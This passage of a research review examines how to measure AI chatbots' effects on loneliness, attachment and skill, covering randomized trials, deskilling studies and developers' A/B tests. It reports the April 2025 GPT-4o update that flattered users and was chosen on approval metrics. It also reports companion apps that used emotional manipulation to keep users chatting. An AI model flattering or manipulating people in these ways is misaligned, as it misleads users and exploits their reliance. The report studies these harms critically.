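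Collecting ratings later would solve only part of the problem. Friendly models were still rated higher after 20 sessions. The moderately friendly setting, with λ at 0.5, produced both the highest engagement ratings and the strongest attachment, while the friendliest setting put people off. A developer who chose among the five versions by how engaging people found them would therefore have picked the one people became most attached to, with no measurable gain in their health.

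Commercial models may already be moving in this direction. Kirk and colleagues had an AI judge rate the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the ratings rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as the researchers' own model with λ set to 0.28.

### Taking AI away from people who use it

Trials that give people a chatbot mostly measure the effects of starting a new habit at researchers' request. Deactivation experiments instead pay existing users to stop, a method researchers had already used to study social media. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser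 extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, the 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group. The p-values in the table show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if giving up AI had no effect.

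| Measure | 14-day group compared with one-day group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 SD | 0.016 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 SD | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 SD | 0.019 |
| Social interactions in daily reports | +0.15 SD | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing in daily reports | +0.13 SD | 0.077 |
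| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | 0.053 |

A fall of 0.10 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Working hours didn't change noticeably, so people don't seem to have socialized more by working less.

In written answers at the end, about 42% of the 14-day group described better social interactions and another 42% described little or no change. In 8% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help they would normally have sought from an AI, for example by getting recipes from relatives or brainstorming with colleagues.

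No transcript could reveal whether a chatbot has replaced contact with another person. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken and gets a correct answer. The log shows a good reply and a satisfied user, and it would look the same whether that person would otherwise have phoned their father or opened a cookbook. Someone who would have phoned has nothing to complain about and may never think of the call they didn't make.

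### How strong the deactivation evidence is

The main result is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Zhao and colleagues registered their loneliness hypothesis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. But they also registered a hypothesis about mood, and a strict correction for testing both would raise the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They corrected the later loneliness result for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.016 to 0.047.

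The researchers had planned the experiment to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times what they found. When an experiment is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant results tend to overestimate it.

Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Someone who has gone without AI for two weeks while answering regular questions about their social life may guess what the researchers expect. The researchers had the comparison group stop using AI for a day to reduce this problem, but that can't have removed it. The lack of any effect on mood is some reassurance, since people who just wanted to say that the break had helped would probably have reported feeling happier too. But it also suggests that the change in loneliness made little difference to how they felt from day to day.

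Everyone in the experiment was willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who rely on it heavily may have refused, and they might have gained more from stopping or found it miserable.

Loss of participants is a more serious concern. In the 14-day group, which could earn an $80 bonus, 86% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, which could earn $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly those whose social lives were going well, the remaining members would be lonelier on average for reasons unrelated to AI. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to allow for differences between people who stayed and people who left, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured. By the follow-up two weeks later, about 30% of the original participants were missing.

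At follow-up, the 14-day group said they were still using AI less, which could explain why they remained less lonely, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. Perhaps the 14-day group stayed less lonely because they had revived friendships that lasted beyond the experiment. The follow-up estimate of 0.16 SD has an uncertainty range of about 0.03 to 0.30 SD, so there is no good evidence that the effect grew after people went back to AI.

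It is also unclear what made the difference. In 9% of the written answers, people mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. Giving up online video for two weeks might have had the same effect. A comparison group that gave up something else would help show how much of the effect came from giving up AI.

Despite these problems, this experiment is more informative than the panel studies about whether everyday AI use makes people lonelier, because the people who stopped using AI were chosen at random. It is reasonable to take the effect seriously but wait for a larger experiment before relying on its estimated size.

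### Short relief and slow displacement

Chatbots make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. This fits the other trials, in which chatbots improved people's mood but had not made them less lonely weeks later. A user who gives a companion five stars after a conversation may be accurately reporting how they feel.

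Some chatbots may do lasting good. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given an app designed to support well-being did better than those without it. Dunn, who worked on both the panel and the student trial, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else.

In the trial of friendliness, Kirk and colleagues varied how warmly a chatbot wrote and found almost no effect on loneliness. In the deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed the chatbot altogether and found that loneliness fell. Both results make sense if loneliness depends less on a chatbot's tone than on whether it replaces conversations with other people. Ten minutes with Replika, added to someone's day by a researcher, may replace very few of those conversations, while someone who has asked ChatGPT everything for three years may have stopped asking friends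 and colleagues.

The deactivation data offer mixed support for this idea. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer before they stopped using it, as we would expect if people lose the habit of asking others slowly. But people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day did not benefit more from stopping, which is hard to explain if time spent with AI directly replaces time spent with people. The trials may not disagree, because an effect of 0.10 SD is far too small for Guingrich and Graziano's trial to have detected.

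### Attachment and addiction

The evidence that people become attached to chatbots is much stronger than the evidence that they become addicted. Guingrich and Graziano had participants play word games or chat with Replika daily, then asked them four weeks after the trial whether they had continued. Of those who answered, 62% of the word-game group were still playing, but only 22% of the Replika group were still chatting. Guingrich and Graziano therefore see no sign that companion chatbots are more addictive than other online activities. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendliest model produced less attachment than a moderately friendly one, which they contrast with drugs, where larger doses usually deepen dependence.

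But these participants were ordinary volunteers, and most had probably never wanted an AI companion. People who seek one out can become far more attached. De Freitas describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology. Grief is a sign of attachment but doesn't show addiction, since people also grieve for pets and friends.

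Companies can also make leaving harder. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with members of the general public, such tactics kept people chatting longer. Long sessions may therefore partly reflect pressure from the app. This pressure appears in the transcript, so a company could find it by reading its own logs.

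Averages from general volunteers may also hide harm to people who are already isolated. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. Isolation may explain both their low well-being and why they confide in an AI, so only a trial could show whether confiding in an AI lowers well-being.

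Asking such users to stop would be the most direct test, but also the riskiest, because it could take away the main comfort of someone with few people to turn to. Researchers could instead let everyone keep their companion and pair a randomly chosen half of the users with a person to text every day, as in the student trial. If that group became less lonely and gradually used the app less, it would suggest that the companion had been making up for a lack of human contact, though it would not show whether the companion had helped cause that lack.

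## Tests of skill after the AI is taken away

A student who asks ChatGPT to solve an equation gets the answer but misses the practice of working it out. Usage logs record only what the student and the AI produce together, which can keep improving while the student's own ability stays the same or declines. The student and the developer may not find out until the student takes an exam without the AI.

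Usage logs also mostly cover the wrong people for studying how skills form. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that the largest collections of usage data mainly show skilled workers using abilities they already have. Trials that measure learning mostly involve students and beginners, and have had at most about 1,000 participants each.

### Baseline, practice and unaided test

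Researchers can measure someone's own ability only while the AI is absent, so the full design has three phases. Everyone first takes a baseline test without AI. The researchers then randomly assign people to work with or without AI for a time. Finally, everyone takes another test without it. The effect is the difference between two changes:

effect on skill = (final score − baseline score, with AI) − (final score − baseline score, without AI)

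Some trials test skill only at the end and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. But without a baseline test, researchers can't tell whether people lost a skill or never acquired it. Suppose both groups start at 60 points, and practice without AI raises scores to 75. If the AI group ends at 65, its members learned 10 points less than they would have without AI, but they lost no skill. If they end at 55, they also lost 5 points of the skill they started with, and only that loss is deskilling. Someone who went from 60 to 65 will correctly feel that they learned something, but has no way of noticing the 10 points they missed.

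### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a GPT-4 tutor that had instructions to give hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. Fan gives the results relative to the students who never had AI:

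| Help during practice | Practice scores | Exam scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | No detectable deficit |

These differences are relative, so if students without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the plain chatbot's users would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students tried to use the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

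Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both versions helped. The tutor more than doubled those scores, but the exam results support no stronger claim than that it removed most or all of the harm.

The harm can last beyond the lesson. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 students. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Fan also cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their performance rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised work. This wasn't a randomized trial, and other things may have changed in the same years. But a company that had only the unsupervised scores would have seen its students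 improve.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a package of Python code for running several operations at once. All had used Python for at least a year, but none had used Trio. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone worked for up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the tasks.

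The summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap in the paper itself is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The AI group would have looked better in a log. Everyone in it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The AI group was also about two minutes faster on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

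The gap in quiz scores between people who had worked with AI and those who had worked without it was widest on debugging, which means finding and diagnosing faults in code. The people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, in three patterns of use with average quiz scores between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked for explanations, either with the code or instead of it, in three patterns with averages between 65% and 86%. Participants chose their own approaches, so the higher scores may partly reflect greater curiosity or ability. An AI developer could find such requests in its logs and guess who was learning, but would need the quiz results to confirm it.

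On average, programmers in the AI group reported learning less than those without AI. A survey question about learning might therefore reveal some of this harm, even though both groups enjoyed the tasks and had little reason to complain.

### Effort after the AI has gone

People may also try less hard once they lose the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people. Participants in the AI groups worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping a problem suggested that a participant was unwilling to try.

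| Trial | People analyzed | Solved after AI use | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after AI use | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a baseline test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak students in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The researchers excluded 43 people from the comparison group and only six from the AI group. When they used a baseline test instead, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

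When the published results are weighted by the number of people in each category of AI use, the AI group's solve rate fell about 4 points from baseline, while the comparison group's rose 1 point. People are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group probably made less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow and tiring. Some people may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. The test came immediately afterwards, so the effect might have worn off within the hour.

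In the same trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar baseline scores, but again they had chosen how to use the assistant.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) influenced that choice by charging for help. Their 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. In the middle phase, about a third of them, chosen at random, could buy cheap hints from a simulated AI, others could buy expensive ones, and the rest had none. Each hint revealed the correct place of one object.

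All three groups improved with practice. Between the baseline and the final test, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap hints. This order is consistent with easy help displacing practice, but the difference between no hints and cheap hints could be due to chance. If the difference is real, people with cheap hints learned less than people without AI, but their skill did not decline.

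Wu and colleagues also tried to predict each person's unaided speed from their speed in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had bought hints and too low for people who hadn't. A developer or employer who judged people by their assisted work would likewise overrate those who relied on AI.

### Help that improves unaided work

AI can also leave people more capable. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had been able to use an assistant scored 0.27 SD higher without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had asked the assistant to write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practiced responding with empathy by writing responses that the AI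 evaluated, and most of the measured skills improved by 0.98 SD.

In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practice mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. People given ChatGPT's hints learned more than people given none, and their gains did not differ clearly from those of people given the tutors' hints.

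All these results would make sense if the effect on skill depends on whether the learner or the AI does the thinking. Learners lose practice when the AI supplies the solution, but practice becomes more useful when the AI comments on their attempt. Fan considers this explanation strong but not established, because the trials randomly assigned the tool and not how people used it. Leaving more of the work to the learner doesn't always help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those who were told what to fix.

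### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

Deskilling in the strict sense means losing a skill one already has. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI.

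The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the drop, but the patients may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. If they had less time per patient after AI arrived, they might have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

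Another objection is that the other measures didn't fall significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main measure, but the fall wasn't significant because the estimate was less precise. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. If the doctors did lose skill, it may have been mainly in spotting less dangerous growths.

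*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was planned in advance and followed 13 Norwegian doctors through all three phases, over 5,013 colonoscopies. The study measured how often the doctors found any polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
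|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, on average. They may have improved through ordinary practice in that time, which would hide any loss from AI. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a drop nearly as large as the Polish one is possible.

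The Polish and Norwegian results could also both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the drop may be temporary. The Norwegian study would also have missed a loss confined to polyps under 5 mm. Its experienced doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have depended on it.

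Two other studies found no sign of harm. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a "reassuring signal", but three years of experience could have masked a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

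### When a lost skill is a harm

People often give up skills without being worse off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study of the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a doctor who no longer has to scan for every polyp can concentrate on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent, faulty or misleading. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should come next.

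Research on earlier tools gives some support to the optimistic view. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a calculator user still has to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can do the whole assignment. It is not yet known whether that difference changes the outcome.

In colonoscopy, the balance depends on how often doctors have to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors also lose 6.0 points whenever they work without it, a clinic breaks even when the share of colonoscopies with AI, *p*, satisfies:

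*p* × 8.1 = (1 − *p*) × 6.0

This gives a break-even share, *p*, of about 43%. A clinic that used AI more often than that would find adenomas in more patients than it did before. However, the doctors in those trials may have become worse without AI, which would make AI look more useful than it is. If they had lost the full 6.0 points, AI's gain over their original level would be only 2.1 points, and the break-even share would rise to 74%. The benefit in everyday practice is also disputed. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI helped doctors of every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in and around US veterans' hospitals. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors.

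A lost skill does the most damage when people need it to check the AI. Users already miss many of a chatbot's errors, and Bastani and colleagues say learning still matters partly because people need to check fallible AI. Forgetting the exact spelling of a command probably does programmers little harm, and Shen and Tamkin left it out of their quiz because a search or an AI can supply it. Losing the ability to spot faulty code is more serious, and the AI group did worst at debugging.

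Suppose an AI writes 1,000 pieces of code, 50 of them with a serious fault. A skilled programmer catches 30 of the faults and misses 20. After a few years of relying on the AI, the same programmer catches only 20 out of 50. Missed faults have risen by half, but the log contains a third fewer corrections, so the developer might think the AI had improved and overlook both the deskilling and the harm from the missed faults.

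A better AI could make up for this. If it produced only 20 faults and the programmer caught five, 15 would slip through, fewer than the 20 that slipped through before. The programmer would be better off on most days but badly prepared for a day when the AI failed in an unusual way. Margondai and colleagues cite aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

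### Longer trials and working adults

The longest follow-up in the randomized trials described here is Barcaui's test after 45 days. Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's for 35 at most. Longer studies exist, but they are weak. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 respondents each time. Participants became less confident that they could verify AI's answers to harder problems, but the study had no comparison group, and some people joined or left between surveys.

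There is also little evidence about adults doing their usual jobs. Shen and Tamkin tested working programmers, but on an unfamiliar tool. They also cite an experiment in which consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI, but not after it was taken away. Those consultants had never gained the skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have. To find out whether experienced accountants or lawyers do, researchers would need to assign some of them to work with AI for a year or more, and then test everyone without it.

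In a year-long study, it would be hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite a stricter warning. The researchers solved this by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens, but few people would accept being recorded for a year, and few employers would forbid AI for that long.

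Fan proposes a more practical design. Everyone would keep their AI, but researchers would randomly vary whether it gave answers, hints or feedback. With people's consent, they would also link usage records to regular tests taken without AI. This could show which kinds of help preserve skill, though not whether any of them is better than working alone. The trials would also have to be updated as the technology changes. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant they tested, because people who delegate a whole task don't have to work out what to ask.

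Colonoscopy is a convenient place to start because clinics can already count how many adenomas each doctor finds with and without AI. Most office jobs have no comparable measure, so researchers would first have to develop tests.

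## Developers' A/B tests and long-running comparison groups

Academics who want to run a long trial have to recruit people, pay them and find a way to keep the comparison group away from AI. Developers can run one more easily because they already have millions of users, decide which version of a product each person gets, and record what people do with it. They routinely run randomized trials on these users, mostly to decide what to launch.

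### From random assignment to launch

In an A/B test, a developer randomly gives each live user one of two versions of a product. For example, a company deciding whether to replace version A of its chatbot with version B might run each user's ID through a hash function, a formula that turns the ID into a random-looking number, and give version B to everyone whose number falls in a certain range. The same ID always produces the same number, so users keep their version when they come back.

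The company then compares the two groups on outcomes it has chosen. When OpenAI tests a new model on a small number of users, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. Staff check whether any difference is larger than chance would usually produce, then launch version B, change it or drop it.

A clear difference between groups in an A/B test is good evidence that the version caused it, but the test detects a harm only if the harm changes something the company measures. Bad tax advice that nobody notices changes neither ratings nor usage figures. A harm can also move a measured outcome in the direction the company wants, since people who come to depend on a chatbot will use it more often.

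### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

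Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had thought HH seemed off, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers felt the model was slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because of favorable results from users. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision.

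Adding more users to this test would not have revealed the problem. The test correctly showed that people liked HH, but none of its outcomes counted flattery as a fault. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval therefore contributed to the sycophancy and then helped HH pass the launch review. Claude's users similarly gave above-average ratings to conversations that fed false beliefs. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

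Complaints revealed a problem that the A/B test had missed. Vocal users objected as soon as HH reached everyone, perhaps because people in a test see only one version and don't know that anything has changed, while after a launch they can compare their experiences. OpenAI then went back to GG, a version from March, but this solved only part of the problem. GG was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. A test of HH against GG could show how much more HH flattered people, but not the harm done by the flattery that both versions had in common.

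OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, which had none, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. It also said that concerns about a model's behavior could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, and that volunteers would sometimes try new models before launch. It promised better A/B tests but did not say what they would measure.

The pressure to raise usage continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model released in August wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but people also return to things they rely on too much, so a company needs a second measure that would get worse if people were returning for bad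 reasons.

### How many users a test needs

Once a company has chosen a suitable outcome, it has to decide how many people to include. Two conventions settle this. The 5% level means that if the versions do not really differ, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if they do differ by a stated amount, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For an outcome measured in SD, such as a loneliness score, these conventions give:

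people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the effect is squared, detecting one half as large takes four times as many people. For a harm that either happens to someone or doesn't, with a rate of *p* in one group and *q* in the other, the formula is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

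| Difference between the versions | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| A harm rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per thousand people | 430,000 |

The last number is so large because few people in the test are harmed. With 430,000 people in each group, the company would be comparing about 430 cases with about 516.

The eight-week persuasion trial, with 3,160 participants, and the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, with 625, were both far too small to detect the rare harm in the last row. OpenAI could form two groups of 430,000 from about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Developers can therefore find small or rare harms that academics working on their own cannot.

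Such a test is realistic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect a version that raised this rate by a fifth, to 0.084%, OpenAI would need about 620,000 people in each group. It would not have to survey them, because it looks for the signs in their messages. But it would have to make sure that a more flattering model wasn't just getting people to voice delusions they already had. OpenAI was not searching conversations for psychological distress when it launched HH.

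Measuring loneliness or skill requires surveys or tests, and few people answer surveys. When Facebook invited its users to take one, about 2.4% of people with ordinary accounts who saw the invitation completed it. At that rate, getting 17,400 responses would require showing the invitation to about 725,000 people.

Measuring people more than once lowers these numbers. If researchers also measure the outcome before the test, they can subtract the part of each person's final score that the first score predicts. The number of people needed falls to:

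original number × (1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two scores, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one predicts the other perfectly). With a correlation of 0.7, a test that needed 17,400 people per group needs about 8,900. Surveying people several times during the test also helps, because averaging their answers evens out good and bad days. Neither method helps much with rare events such as a first psychotic episode, since almost nobody has had one beforehand.

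Harms that fall on a minority of users are hard to detect in an average. Suppose a new version makes 10% of users lonelier by 0.1 SD and does not affect the rest. The average effect is only 0.01 SD, and detecting it takes about 157,000 people per group. If the company could identify the vulnerable 10% from their behavior before the test, it would need only 1,570 of them per group. It has to use behavior from before the test because the new version could change how people behave, and therefore who looks vulnerable.

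A company that checks many outcomes is likely to get false alarms. If it tests for 20 unrelated harms at the 5% level and none of them is real, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a stricter cutoff of 0.25% for each harm brings that chance back to about 5%, but the company then needs about 1.9 times as many people to be equally likely to detect a real harm. A large developer can include that many people more easily than a university can.

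### Holdout groups at Facebook and Twitter

Most of the harms that worry people about AI build up slowly, so a test that ends at launch cannot track them. To do that, a company can withhold the feature from some users, called a holdout group, for months or years after launch. Social media companies have done this for more than a decade.

In 2013, Facebook began keeping advertisements out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. A hash of each new user's ID determines which group they join, and they stay in it for as long as they use Facebook. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this ad-free group to estimate how much the ads reduced people's enjoyment. In 2022, they asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would leave Facebook for a month in exchange for a random amount between $5 and $100. A few of those who accepted,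 chosen at random, later received the offer for real, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

The researchers used the share of users who refused at each price to calculate the sum at which half would leave. It was $31.95 for people who had never had ads in their feed and $31.04 for people who had, a difference that could easily be chance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, about 10% of Facebook's value to the typical user. Ads may therefore do little harm to people's enjoyment of Facebook, or the useful things people discover through ads may offset the annoyance.

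This is reassuring about ads in a feed, with two reservations. First, the response rate was 3.1% in the group without ads and 2.4% in the group with them, a gap too large to be chance. Respondents in the two groups may therefore no longer have been alike, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with and without weights to correct for this. Second, the price people put on a product is a questionable measure of whether it is good for them. Someone who can't stop scrolling might demand a lot of money to quit. This would be a serious problem with AI companions, because a high price could be a symptom of emotional reliance.

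Twitter's holdout group showed an effect of feed ranking that users could not have noticed. In 2016, Twitter began to order feeds by predicted interest but left a random 1% of users with the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the new feed. They counted how many people in each group saw posts by politicians in seven countries.

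In Canada, the new feed increased the reach of Liberal politicians' posts by 43% and of Conservatives' by 167%. In the United Kingdom, the increases were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries, while Germany showed no clear difference. Party made no clear difference to how much individual politicians gained. Both results can be true because a party's total reach also depends on how far its politicians' audiences overlap. A user with the new feed would have seen only a few more posts from one side, and could not have known what the old feed would have contained.

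People with the old feed still saw posts that others had found through the new feed and shared, which probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the new feed kept changing during the study.

The second problem would be worse for AI developers, because they replace whole models. A holdout group kept on an old model would miss years of improvements, including safer replies to people in distress. Withholding a single feature from some users makes more sense. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. If a random 0.5% of users had never had memory turned on, OpenAI could compare how often ChatGPT agreed with users in each group and how those users were doing a year later.

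Developers need to set up a comparison group before a feature launches. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Turning the ranked feed on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. While the ranked feed was on, people had started following conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was turned off. A company that removes a feature from some users only after seeing signs of harm may find no change and wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect.

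### Meta's deactivation studies

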